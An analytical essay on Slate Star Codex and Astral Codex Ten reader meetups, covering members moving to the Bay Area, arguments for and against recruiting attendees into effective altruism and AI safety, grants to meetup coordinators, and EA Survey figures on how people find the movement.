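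In the 2018 essay, the Vancouver organizer described how local groups lost members. Melbourne had perhaps the strongest rationalist community outside the Bay Area, with its own nonprofits, companies and shared houses. Then a generation of its members left at about the same time to work on existential risk. The community recovered, which the organizer attributes to luck. Seattle lost at least six people in under two years, including some organizers. Its reading group, which had worked through all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, stopped meeting regularly for over a year, and the rationalist community survived by merging with the local effective altruists. Vancouver lost fewer people, largely because Canadians find it hard to get permanent residence in the United States.

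A former San Francisco resident wrote in *PSA*, a LessWrong post, that even that city kept losing rationalists to Berkeley and Oakland, and that the ease of moving across the bay made them more likely to leave.

The author argues that a group can withstand losing its best people if it develops new ones just as fast, but that most groups could not do this. If enough groups collapsed, Berkeley would run out of recruits too. In 2020, *One hub, or many?* similarly argued that when a meetup group's best people leave for the Bay Area, the group gets much worse or disappears.

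The departures also discouraged those who stayed. Mowshowitz said he would gladly build something in New York but had stopped trying because he did not know how to keep Berkeley from taking it apart. The New Yorker who hosted the meetup could not recommend that anyone invest heavily in the rationalist community unless they planned to move. Someone quoted in the essay's comments had lost all motivation to look after newcomers ten years younger who would leave as soon as they became useful.

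These are sincere accounts from people who were there, but nobody counted how many members arrived and how many left. The author knew Melbourne and Seattle mainly from conversations and asked people there for corrections. All four cities also had LessWrong groups before Meetups Everywhere began. Groups that started with a Meetups Everywhere round may lose fewer people to Berkeley, because many of the blog's readers have no attachment to LessWrong and no reason to move there. But losing even one person is hard on a group with six regulars.

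Some commenters rejected the complaint. One objected to the word "raiding" because the people who move have made up their own minds, and argued that an AI safety researcher in Japan would probably achieve more by joining an existing team than by trying to found one at home. The same commenter looked at surveys of effective altruists and of the blog's readers and found plenty of medium-sized communities, with no sign that one or two cities had absorbed the rest. Another replied that a survey counts everyone equally, so it would not show the loss of the few people who keep a group going. That is a good answer, and it applies to attendance figures too. The New Yorker with the penthouse said that people also move the other way, including his wife and several of his best friends, who had come from the Bay Area. He said he saw the benefit of his work on the local group by the following Tuesday.

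Better local meetups would probably not have kept many of those who left for the Bay Area. A reply to *One hub, or many?* argued that the Bay Area stands out for its number of jobs at organizations close to the community. Its social life often disappointed newcomers because many rationalist gatherings are private. One commenter on a later post began working to revive LessWrong while living in Austin and flying in for reunions and seasonal gatherings. He moved to the Bay Area only in October 2016, to work for MIRI.

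For anyone whose chief concern is AI safety, people like him are the reason to have local groups. The Long-Term Future Fund justified its Moscow grant partly by saying that it expected most progress on the long-term future to happen in the English-speaking world, so it wanted talented people to move there from Russia. Some people in Moscow had the same idea. In 2016 Kocherga's regulars formed an effective altruist team of five or six. By Matyukhin's account, those who put AI safety first mostly wanted to study mathematics and computer science and eventually work somewhere like MIRI. The team fell apart for lack of time and a shared plan.

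LessWrong cites CFAR's 2017 impact report, which found that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of a participant's increased impact. This is weak evidence that moving itself helps, because people often move after finding a good job, and the job may account for the difference. CFAR was also assessing its own programme.

If members contribute by moving away, a group's size is a poor measure of its value. Seattle's group looked like a failure in the year its reading group stopped, but the people who had left may have been doing its most useful work. Still, someone has to introduce new people to the subject. According to a comment on *Location discussion takeaways* (2020), having every organization in one place would be best for getting work done, but recruitment would benefit most from a healthy community near every major university and in every technology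 centre.

Mingyuan wrote that post when the pandemic had scattered people and MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley. She estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic and argued for staying, because a community can easily break up when it tries to move. She and her housemates could think of only five people they knew who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. Others saw no need for a default destination. In the EA Forum discussion *Say Nay to the Bay as the Default*, an organizer in Austin expected new centres to appear as effective altruists settled in cities they liked and did good work there.

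By 2022 the Vancouver organizer, who no longer ran a group, had revised this view, writing in *Changes in Community Dynamics* that effective altruism now caused much more of the migration and drew people to the Bay Area from all over the world. Rationalists elsewhere seemed less resentful, perhaps because AI now seemed so urgent that spreading the community out was no longer a priority. The organizer still worried about the rate of migration. The Centre for Effective Altruism was advertising its grants for local organizers partly as preparation for other jobs in the movement, so successful organizers were more likely to leave.

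A commenter from Philadelphia doubted that this was much of a loss. The commenter had reluctantly concluded that the city's few ambitious people did little for everyone else, and said that both the blog's meetups and the effective altruists' too often included someone explaining that free will is an illusion and solving problems is therefore pointless. But the commenter had earlier urged people who can work well online to stay where they are, so that someone in Minneapolis who fails a university entrance exam has people nearby to turn to.

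## The case for recruiting at meetups

Movement between local groups and the Bay Area is mostly towards the Bay Area. In autumn 2019, however, a few effective altruists travelled from there to look for recruits, joining Scott Alexander on the East Coast part of his tour of Slate Star Codex meetups. One of them was Buck Shlegeris, who was doing research and outreach at MIRI. That November he explained their aims on the EA Forum, and his account still seems to be the fullest case for recruiting at the blog's meetups.

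Shlegeris listed four goals. The first was to meet promising people at the meetups and move them into "the EA recruiting pipeline". The second was to spend time with promising newcomers to effective altruism, such as members of student groups. He thought the careers charity 80,000 Hours was finding people who were excited about AI safety but knew little about it yet, and that a few hours with someone who had worked in the field could help them a lot. The third was to visit effective altruists who were "in holding", for instance in a doctoral programme or a tech job that paid for their donations. A visit might motivate them to do something more useful within about a year, or give them contacts who could tell them about openings. The fourth, less important to him, was to swap arguments with the most committed effective altruists and get to know them better.

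Only the first goal was about readers who had not yet joined the movement, so the trip could have gone very well without the meetups recruiting anyone. But Alexander's presence made that goal easier to pursue, since about six times as many people as usual came to the meetups he visited.

### Why talk to people who have already heard the argument

Shlegeris argues that people who know effective altruists only through the internet miss much of their reasoning. Experienced effective altruists have never written down some of their arguments. Other arguments are hard to find, or assume background that a newcomer does not know how to acquire.

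Shlegeris also said that an argument can be good enough to show that a conclusion deserves serious thought and still have holes that take a lot of work to fill. He admitted that effective altruists, himself included, sometimes offer only an argument of this kind and then act as if it should have persuaded people. One way he notices this mistake is by arguing with people who have thought about the subject more than he has.

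So a clever person who hears the sketch and rejects it may be reacting sensibly. Shlegeris gave three examples of his own "weird beliefs": that AI poses an existential risk, that people should consider working on effective altruist projects, and that humanity should eventually think about remaking the world on a large scale for the sake of animals. He found that when smart people doubted these, they had often noticed something true that the arguments they had seen did not address. Writing a better essay would not help much, because one that addressed every possible concern would be "incredibly long". He concluded that people who have thought a lot about these ideas can often do a lot of good by talking to people who have heard them and remain unpersuaded.

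Suppose a programmer has read that an advanced AI might pursue goals nobody intended, and doubts it because engineers could test the system before releasing it. A general essay may mostly cover other objections. At a meetup, someone who works on the problem can address testing directly, explain why a system might behave differently once it is in use, and admit how much of the doubt is still reasonable.

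The blog's readers suit this argument well. Alexander had been writing about AI and effective altruism for years, so people at his meetups had probably come across the ideas, yet more than half of the readers surveyed in 2017 explicitly did not identify with effective altruism. His announcement also told readers to come even if they felt awkward or did not think they were typical readers. According to Slate Star Codex, many people on the tour told him that they had come only because of that sentence.

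Alexander suggested that closer ties with effective altruism might also help the meetups with their shortage of organizers. Women seemed more willing than men to start groups, and effective altruism had a higher share of women than his readership did.

The argument explains why a conversation might change a sceptic's mind, but there can be other reasons. In a comment on Shlegeris's post, one effective altruist described first seeing the ideas as "weird abstract stuff" and later as something that impressive people believed and that one could build a career around. The commenter thought that much of this change came from liking the people and finding them interesting. Liking the people may well draw in more recruits than having objections answered, but it would work just as well if the argument were bad.

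### What came of the tour

Shlegeris reported that his predictions "mostly matched my impressions of what happened". He did not say how many people he had met, put in touch with an employer or persuaded of anything, and neither he nor his companions seem to have published a count since. He wrote about six weeks after the tour ended, which was long enough to judge whether the conversations had gone well but too soon to know whether many people had changed career. His own hopes for the people "in holding" extended to a year.

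The most direct report of recruitment comes from an organizer who had run meetups in Houston, Texas. In 2022 they wrote on the EA Forum that the Meetups Everywhere rounds had helped them "find and recruit EA focused individuals", whom they then introduced to an existing effective altruist organizer in the city. They hoped to do the same at a meetup in Norfolk, Virginia, that September. The organizer presented this as a single anecdote and did not say how many people there were or whether they were already interested in effective altruism. Still, the account shows that the rounds can lead to recruitment without visitors from the Bay Area, as long as the host knows where to send people.

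The comment replied to a post encouraging effective altruists to host meetups in that year's round. The commenter had interviewed many effective altruist, rationalist and Astral Codex Ten groups, and said that they had often started during one of Alexander's rounds, because that was the first time enough people came. If so, the rounds may help recruitment indirectly by giving people in a city a group to join.

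A Berlin organizer made a similar case for the rationalist community. Before one Astral Codex Ten meetup, the organizer worried that a room for about 30 people would be too small, because people who had never attended before had sent emails. The organizer compared the blog to Yudkowsky's Sequences and called it "a membership funnel". But by that comparison, people join mostly because of the writing, and the meetup gives those who already like the blog somewhere to go.

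### A month in one place

The tour convinced Shlegeris that there was a more efficient way to do the same thing. He and his companions had spent less than a day in each city and missed anyone who was not free then. Alexander also wished he had more time with the people he met, since he spoke to many of them for only about three minutes each. Even at that rate, speaking to all 140 people at the Boston meetup would have taken him seven hours. Shlegeris had much longer conversations in mind. If each lasts two hours, a visitor with twenty hours in a city can hold only ten, so it matters a lot to find the right people.

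He proposed that effective altruists try residencies. In his example, Alice does her usual job from the East Coast for a month. She stays mostly in Boston with effective altruists she wants to know better, and spends her evenings at meetups and parties. She also visits New York for a weekend and Yale, or another place with promising newcomers, for a few days. She visits places twice if she can, to meet the people her first contacts recommended.

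Twenty hours spread over a ten-day stay are worth more than twenty hours in a row, because Alice can see people when they are free. She also spreads the cost of travel over more conversations. If she talks to people for only a few hours a day, she may be able to do it when she would have been socializing anyway, and so lose little work.

Shlegeris expected most of the drawbacks to fall on the visitor. Someone has to arrange the events and conversations. The visitor may sleep badly in other people's houses, work at a worse desk and miss colleagues, and most people dislike being away from home for long. Some of this is easy to fix with a hotel room, a large monitor or a rented office, but a job that depends on working with others in person is harder to do while travelling.

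The visitor also has to come across well. Neel Nanda, then a student at Cambridge whose judgement on outreach Shlegeris trusted, worried that someone from a more established community "could come across as patronising/arrogant" in a smaller one, or as weird. He added that good social skills may not carry over to another culture. A Bay Area effective altruist who seemed normal at home might strike people in Britain as too outgoing and sure of themselves, and even asking a stranger for a one-on-one conversation might take more confidence than is usual there.

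Shlegeris called this a crucial point. He suggested that visitors bring someone whose social skills complement their own and go where they already know local members, who can quickly tell them how things are going. He also thought visitors should speak only for themselves. A visitor who does not claim to represent effective altruism can be open about unusual opinions, and listeners are less likely to assume that everyone in the movement shares them.

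At least one local group wanted such visitors. The coordinator of EA Berlin replied that the group had about 30 regulars, and that some ten people there studied or worked on AI-related subjects and were interested in AI safety. Most of its keenest members had moved to Britain or the United States for jobs, and those who remained had little personal contact with effective altruist organizations. The coordinator offered to arrange meetups, introductions and a place to stay. The commenter who had stressed the value of liking people wondered whether video or phone calls could do much the same with less trouble, though a caller could not attend a meetup.

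The residencies that followed seem to have taken place at universities. Students from Stanford's effective altruism group ran some on the East Coast, and in *All of Ashley Lin's Comments + Replies*, Lin judged one at the University of Pennsylvania "quite successful". Lin, an organizer there, spent more than 20 hours a week supporting it and learned from the visitors how to run one-on-one conversations and weekly dinners. But she warned against getting too enthusiastic about residencies because of one example. Penn's example is even weaker evidence for residencies built around the blog's meetups, because a university has hundreds of students within walking distance who are choosing a career, while a reader group may have six regulars who already have jobs.

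### What funders paid for

By 2021 Shlegeris, who posts under his first name, Buck, was helping to decide grants at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build up the movement. One aim of its parent organization, EA Funds, is to recruit talented people who can work on important problems. That July Buck and Zabel (2021), in *Funds are available to support LessWrong groups, among others*, invited groups that discussed blogs popular with effective altruists, including Astral Codex Ten, to apply for money. They suggested that organizers ask for $20 to $50 an hour, depending on the local cost of living, and said that working only part-time or being happy to volunteer should not stop them from asking. Claire Zabel worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects, but wrote in a personal capacity.

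Hardly any of the blog's groups applied to the fund. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of Buck and Zabel's post, one of the fund's managers recalled more than 25 applications from effective altruist groups since September, but fewer than three from Astral Codex Ten groups. The manager guessed, without much confidence, that about two-thirds of the difference was because there were fewer Astral Codex Ten groups, and the rest was because those groups did not know they could apply. Alexander advertised meetups in 170 cities that autumn, but many were probably one-off events with few expenses, so the first explanation could still be right.

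The three organizers who replied on LessWrong raised other problems. All of them either wanted an easier way to announce a meetup on several websites at once or had found doing so a nuisance. One, from New York, also wanted a friendlier way to share the addresses of members who hosted meetups at home. The group made people fill in a short form first, which had almost put the New Yorker off joining. A central coordinator can do more about these problems than paying each organizer can, and most of the grant money for meetups has gone to coordination.

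| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Robi Rahman | $4,000 | Part-time work building the rationalist community |
| December 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Skyler Crossman | $130,000 | A year of developing rationalist organization worldwide |
| March 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | Wesley Fenza | $5,000 | A year of Astral Codex Ten meetups in Philadelphia |
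| April 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | Skyler Crossman | $22,000 | Meetups Everywhere |
| April 2023 | EA Infrastructure Fund | New York's rationalist group | about $1,000 | Rationalist meetups |
| 2025 | EA Infrastructure Fund | – | about $86,000 | Meetup coordination |

Skyler Crossman coordinates the meetup rounds. The stated purpose of his largest grant is broader than the blog's meetups, so not all of the $130,000 should count as spending on them. Some of it probably supported his first months as coordinator. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 267*, Alexander announced an online conference that Crossman would hold for meetup organizers on April 1, 2023, especially those planning their first meetup.

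The Long-Term Future Fund published its reasons only for the $22,000 grant. Oliver Habryka, the manager who assessed that application, wanted a wider range of communities to work on things he considered important for the future. He felt this more strongly after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. He thought the blog's meetups were among the best candidates because they could grow into communities that overlapped with effective altruism but had different norms.

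Habryka did not want the meetups to become a recruiting operation. Many of them had no great ambition to improve the long-term future, and he thought pressure to acquire one would probably do more harm than good. Organizers would be taking money from effective altruist institutions to produce talent, while their members came to learn interesting things and meet similar people. He feared this mismatch would tempt organizers to deceive their members and could stop healthy groups from forming. He had not worked out the right relationship, and approved the grant largely because it was small. His case for funding meetups differs from Shlegeris's because he valued the groups partly for being separate from effective altruism.

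The New York grant fits Shlegeris's view more closely. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for rationality meetups in New York City* gives its purpose as "increasing exposure to and engagement with effective altruism". It was the smallest grant in the table and the only one with such an aim in its description.

Even the larger sums are modest by the standards of AI safety. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund made several grants of $80,000 to $100,000 for one person to spend a year on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Skyler's two grants from the fund would together pay for about one and a half to two years of such work. If they led even one capable person who would not otherwise have entered the field to spend a decade in it, they could easily have been worth the money, although someone would still have had to pay that person's salary. This does not show that the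 meetups had any such effect, and neither fund seems to have published an estimate.

The reasons for the 2025 grant are less clear. Besceli (2025), a manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, listed the fund's usual aims as awareness of effective altruism, careers, donations and support for existing members. A grant for meetups could serve any of these except perhaps donations. The grant was about 3% of the $2.8 million Besceli expected the fund to give out that year. He promised a report on past grants but did not discuss this one.

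That grant does not seem to have solved the coordinator's money problems, since repayments to hosts slowed in spring 2026 and Slime Mold Time Mold appealed for money that August.

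## The case against treating meetups as a recruiting ground

Since the first round of meetups in 2017, some organizers and readers have said that people come for company, and that a clique or someone promoting a cause will drive them away. Oliver Habryka, who funded the meetups, later shared this worry and did not want them to become a recruiting operation. Academic critics of AI safety have a separate complaint, that a field that recruits from the readers of a few blogs, and then from those readers' friends, will end up with people who are too much alike.

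### People who come for company

In 2017, 50% of the blog's readers said they did not identify with LessWrong and 54% said they did not identify with effective altruism, so between 4% and 50% rejected both labels. These figures are encouraging for someone like Buck Shlegeris, who wanted to talk to people who had heard the arguments and remained unpersuaded, but they are more of a warning for hosts. If attendees resemble readers, about half the people at a typical meetup would say they are not effective altruists. Attendees may feel closer to both communities than other readers do, especially when a rationalist group hosts the meetup, but nobody seems to have surveyed them separately.

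*SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* reports that one organizer in that round feared rationalists would take over without meaning to. People with a shared background in LessWrong might outnumber the others and dominate the conversation, making new fans of the blog less likely to join in. A common icebreaker, whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Scott Alexander was "the rightful caliph", probably added to the problem, because it would mean little to someone who had never heard of Yudkowsky.

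In the comments on Slate Star Codex's retrospective, a reader called JacobT described going to a first meetup in 2019 that turned out to be "a re-branded regular Less wrong meetup". Most of it was a short lecture and a word game that a few people played while the rest watched. JacobT felt very out of place, met almost nobody and did not plan to return. Nobody in this account tried to recruit JacobT, so it is better evidence against lectures at introductory meetups than against recruiting, but it does show that a group can lose a newcomer by holding its usual meeting.

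Two established rationalist groups kept few of their newcomers in 2017, which fits this complaint. The evidence would be much stronger if groups devoted to the blog had also reported their retention and had kept more of their newcomers.

Another commenter, Paul Brinkley, went to the meetup in Washington, DC, expecting to meet people who liked to discuss contentious subjects without yelling and who had unusual combinations of traits, such as being gay and supporting Donald Trump. He said he was never disappointed. A commenter who hosted meetups in the southern Bay Area never planned any content, and said that a set article or topic would make a meetup less attractive.

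Some readers also disagree with the cause. Frederic Mari disliked mixing effective altruism with rationality because he thought that helping more people in poor countries was counterproductive given climate change. Another commenter replied that many effective altruists would reject his priorities but would gladly discuss them, and that 80,000 Hours ranked climate change as the ninth most important cause. After looking at the list, Mari conceded that his goals and those of effective altruists might not conflict after all.

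This is roughly what supporters of recruiting hope for, although it happened in the blog's comments, not at a meetup. The same commenter said that effective altruists show the public photogenic causes and use "subtle advertisements" to nudge people with technical or policy skills towards other work. People who come to a meetup for conversation may not like finding out that they were the target of such advertisements.

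### The invitation

Alexander does not mention a cause in his invitation. In the autumn 2019 version, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) reproduced, he told readers not to feel unwelcome just because they were new to the blog, differed demographically from its average reader, or "hate SSC and everything it stands for". By 2024 he had extended this reassurance to people who did not want to buy anything at the cafe.

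So many people on his 2019 tour told Alexander they had come because of the invitation that he recommended including something similar for any kind of meetup, as long as it is true. He heard this only from people who came, so he does not know how many stayed away despite the invitation. Still, the first comment under his retrospective was from a reader who said the sentence always made them want to attend, and that only a scheduling conflict had stopped them that year. The joke about hating the blog probably helps, because someone who worries about being the wrong sort of reader can relax a little if even people who hate it are welcome.

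Recruiting could make the invitation less sincere. A host who welcomes everyone but gives most attention to people who might change careers has not exactly broken a promise, but the others may feel their welcome was conditional. But the meetups have never been entirely separate from the wider community. The 2019 announcement, for example, suggested that hosts mention a rationalist website for finding friends and dates.

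In the comments on the autumn 2024 list, someone asked whether the welcome extended to people permanently banned from LessWrong. Skyler, the current coordinator, had mixed feelings. The welcoming sentence persuades hesitant people to come, they have a good time, and the local group is better for having them. Skyler had argued with a few organizers who did not want to make room for certain attendees. But organizers still have the right to turn someone away. A draft of the announcement said so in a footnote, which Skyler removed because nobody was known to have used the invitation against an organizer and the footnote might have scared off anxious readers.

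In the same comment, Skyler called the meetups "a landing pad and an introduction for a lot of weirdos" and liked that they mixed branches of the community that might otherwise never meet. Such an introduction is a kind of recruitment, but Skyler was describing an introduction to a large and varied social world, of which effective altruism and AI safety are only parts. Some groups meet in pubs and expect people to get a bit drunk, while others meet in classrooms where alcohol is banned.

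The natural reply to the objection is that people can learn about a cause without anyone pressing them to join it. AI and existential risk came up in ordinary conversation at the 2017 meetups. An effective altruist who mentions their job when asked is only making conversation. A host who wants to devote a meetup to AI risk can say so in the listing, as the Copenhagen host did in 2026, and readers can decide whether to attend.

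This reply works better for large meetups than for small ones. One recruiter among the 140 people in Boston is easy to avoid, but two at a meetup of six will shape the conversation for everyone, and most meetups are small. Nobody seems to have compared retention at meetups with and without recruiters, so the size of the harm is uncertain, as is the number of recruits.

### Who comes through the blog

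The five meetups that reported gender figures in 2017 were 78% to 100% male, roughly like the blog's readership. If they were typical, meetups drew a group not much narrower than the readership, and a recruiter who relied on the blog instead would reach much the same people.

However, meetups may select by temperament. One very introverted commenter on the 2019 retrospective argued that gatherings attract extroverts, who then put off the few introverts who come. Another commenter, who helped run a meetup, replied that some of its attendees seemed very introverted. One had arrived, left for a while and come back, and eventually managed a fairly brief conversation with the commenter.

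The evidence on gender is better for the blog than for the meetups. In the 2024 EA Survey, 9.9% of men and 3.4% of women said they had first heard of effective altruism through Astral Codex Ten. At these rates, in a movement with two men for every woman, about 85% of the people who first heard of it through the blog would be men. How often respondents cited the blog and several other sources as factors in their involvement also differed by gender and race.

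| Involvement factor | Men | Women | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 28.8% | 13.1% | 26.4% | 17.2% |
| LessWrong | 23.7% | 11.3% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| GiveWell | 38.1% | 26.4% | 37.4% | 26.3% |
| Podcasts | 22.4% | 18.3% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Online EA community | 7.4% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| EA Virtual Programs (online courses) | 6.3% | 10.7% | 5.8% | 12.0% |

Men were more than twice as likely as women to name the blog or LessWrong. Respondents who were non-binary or described their own gender named the blog almost as often as men did (25.8%). The racial gap for the blog was smaller, and the survey's analysts reported no racial difference in how many people first heard of effective altruism there.

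If far more men than women read the blog, more men will credit it even if the posts persuade both equally well, so these figures do not show that its arguments appeal less to women. The analysts also gave no separate figures for the blog's meetups.

### Blogs, friends and hiring

Researchers who study AI safety from outside the field have described how it can keep drawing on the same circles. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues argue that communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their view, community-building and research reinforce each other.

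Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about AI. The student decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models at a tech company, then realizes that the community that shaped these decisions is also influencing governments, universities and the press. This looks much like the recruitment pipeline, but with a student group in place of the blog's meetups.

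Shazeda Ahmed, the paper's lead author, described the recruits in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Many had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They started with blogs on these subjects and moved on to a small canon of books. Ahmed thought the community was much less interdisciplinary than people claimed, but that most of the interviewees were very earnest.

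Ahmed had also met people in effective altruist clothing who said they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. Above all, many seemed to want somewhere to discuss these ideas and be taken seriously. This makes it harder to separate socializing from recruiting. A person may come to a meetup purely for the company, make friends who work on AI safety, and later take up their concerns without anyone trying to recruit them.

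Friendships can matter again when organizations hire. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, blames "a small, homogeneous community" for giving ideas too little scrutiny. It quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who, when choosing people for a new team, found it much easier to consider someone familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet. Choosing familiar people saves time, but new staff will then tend to resemble the people the employer already knows. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much AI safety work, so the site has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

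Hiring through friends could benefit a reader who attends meetups in Berkeley, where some of the other guests may be hiring, but it probably won't help a reader in a town with six regulars. It is therefore a stronger objection to recruiting at a few large meetups than to the rounds as a whole.

The critics worry more about what such a group will choose to work on. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the argument, made by people in AI ethics, that AI alignment researchers are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, and that this leaves them unable to see how urgent some social problems are.

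*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) looked for signs of this in published research. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of those on AI ethics.

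The classification may make these gaps look larger. Each paper could belong to only one category, and the definitions put discrimination under ethics and risks such as misuse or loss of control under safety. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore almost always count as ethics. Silva and Oduro would answer that they object to this very boundary. But they did not study how the researchers had entered the field, so their results cannot show that narrow recruitment produced a narrow agenda. People who already worry about losing control of AI are also the most likely to apply for jobs preventing it, and a more varied group of them might choose the same problems.

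A close-knit field may also get too little outside checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), a pilot study of ten alignment papers, found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The result is only suggestive because the sample was small and one person coded it, and a lack of time or money for replication could explain it as well as friendship between researchers could.

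### Whether other routes make up for it

Supporters of the meetups can point out that women were better represented among organizers than among readers in 2019, but a large majority of organizers were probably still men. Alexander found that the ratio of women to men was slightly less than twice as high among organizers as among readers. If one reader in ten were a woman, a full doubling of that ratio would make about 18% of organizers women.

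One organizer wondered whether having a woman in charge might also attract more people. The best attended of his group's three rounds was the only one a woman had organized, and he could think of no other difference between the announcements. But another commenter pointed out that her announcement had appeared under a pseudonym that didn't look like a person's name, so newcomers were unlikely to have known that the organizer was a woman.

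A better reply is that the movement also recruits elsewhere. Women in the 2024 survey were more likely than men to have first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact (about 25% against 15%), 80,000 Hours (19.5% against 14.3%) or a local or university group (11.4% against 7.2%). Non-white respondents were more likely than white respondents to have first heard of it from 80,000 Hours (22.4% against 13.4%) or a group (11.6% against 7.5%).

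In these figures, women were more likely to have heard of the movement from someone they knew, while men were more likely to have found it through a blog that anyone can read. This counts against the view that recruiting through friends is what keeps the movement narrow. People make friends at local meetups, but they find the meetups through the blog, and the few attendance figures from 2017 suggest that recruiting through the blog largely determines who attends.

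People now also have other routes into AI safety. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The number of cities in the blog's autumn meetup rounds has grown very little since 2021, so the meetups can't account for much of that increase.

The meetups' narrowness therefore matters less if they are one small source of recruits among many. It still matters to a recruiter choosing between an evening with the blog's readers and one with a university group, where more of the people hearing about effective altruism for the first time are likely to be women.

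## How many effective altruists came through the blog

The blog is a moderately important route into effective altruism, well behind personal contacts and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In the 2024 EA Survey, 8.4% of respondents said they had first heard of the movement through the blog, and 25.4% said it had been important in getting them involved. Both figures are probably too high, because Alexander had advertised the survey to his readers. Excluding respondents who reached the survey through his blog, the figures fall to 4.6% and 16.8%, which are probably too low.

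We can learn almost nothing about the meetups from the survey, because none of the published results lists them separately. Someone who joined because of a meetup might have ticked "personal contact", a local group, the blog itself or "other".

### Who answers the survey

The EA Survey began in 2014 and was a volunteer project for some years. The research organization Rethink Priorities now runs it. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited everyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had anything to do with the community, "however loosely". About 2,100 people took part, down from more than 3,500 in 2022.

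Nobody has a list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so the EA Survey's organizers email past respondents and ask newsletters, websites and local groups to share links, each tagged to show where respondents came from. Whetstone and Hurford's *EA Survey 2018 Series* gives a full count for that year. Of 3,537 respondents, 1,228 came through the movement's main newsletter, 441 through the EA Forum, 223 through 80,000 Hours, 143 (4%) through Slate Star Codex and 22 through LessWrong.

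The makeup of a sample like this depends on who advertises the survey and how many of their readers respond. McGeoch and Hurford, who described the methods of the 2017 survey, gave a hypothetical example. Suppose the blog has 500 effective altruists among its readers, all men, and 400 of them answer. A Facebook group has 1,000, all women, and 100 of them answer. Men are one-third of these 1,500 people but 80% of the sample. The organizers could correct this if they knew the true size of each group, but they don't.

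The people who run the survey think it misses many people with weak ties to the movement, since someone who has read a couple of articles is unlikely to see it or bother to fill it out.

The survey asks where respondents first heard of effective altruism and, separately, which factors were important in getting them involved. The second question was slightly broader in 2018, when it also covered anything that had shifted their actions toward effective altruism. In 2024, respondents who selected at least one factor chose 3.7 on average.

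The first question relies heavily on memory. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford, who analysed the 2017 answers, pointed out that respondents may be recalling events from five or more years earlier, and may have come across several sources at about the same time. In the comments, a reader noticed that some people apparently credited Slate Star Codex with introducing them to effective altruism years before the blog existed. Another reader suggested that they meant Alexander's earlier writing elsewhere. That is plausible, and if so, some of the blog's recruits may have found effective altruism through his posts on LessWrong.

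The blog and LessWrong are hard to separate as routes into effective altruism. In *EA Survey 2019*, Moss examined comments from 35 people who had first heard of the movement through the blog. A fifth of them also mentioned LessWrong, and some couldn't say which of the two had come first. Six people named the same post, "Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable", in which Alexander argues for giving a tenth of one's income to charity.

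Moss reported no comments about the blog's meetups among these 35. By contrast, among 58 people who elaborated on finding effective altruism through LessWrong, 14% mentioned an in-person event and 14% a local group. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that people who selected the blog in 2019 mostly meant the writing.

### First-heard shares since 2018

| Survey | The blog | LessWrong | 80,000 Hours | Personal contact | Local or university group |
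|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5% | 12% | 8% | 16% | 5% |
| 2019 | 6.8% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 14% | 5.2% |
| 2020 | about 5% | about 8% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 7–8% |
| 2022 | 4.4% | – | 13.5% | 22.6% | – |
| 2024 | 8.4% | 6–7% | 15.8% | 17.9% | about 8% |

Some of these figures are estimates. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* gives only a range for how much the shares of the blog, LessWrong and local groups had changed since 2019. The 2024 LessWrong figure combines separate figures for men and women. Only a ranking is available for 2017, and the blog came fourth among the named sources, behind personal contacts, LessWrong and other books, articles or blogs.

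With samples of this size, chance could easily move the blog's share by about a percentage point, so the difference between 5% in 2018 and 4.4% in 2022 is not evidence of a decline. Chance does not explain the jump to 8.4%.

The list of answers also changed. In 2019, Rethink Priorities added options for podcasts and university courses and split a general option for books, articles and blogs in two, then merged the two parts again in 2020. The blog kept its own option throughout, but some of its readers may have ticked the general one. In 2019, about a tenth of those who explained their choice of "article or blog post" named Slate Star Codex. Counting such people under the blog would raise its share by about half a percentage point. The problem is minor, and in 2024 only about six people who ticked the general option named Alexander.

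### Correcting for the respondents the blog sent

In December 2024, Alexander put a one-sentence notice at the top of his weekly *Open Thread 360*, telling readers who identified as effective altruists that Rethink Priorities wanted them to take its survey. The blog sent 14.6% of respondents, or about 300 people, more than any source except direct emails (29.4%) and 80,000 Hours (18.5%).

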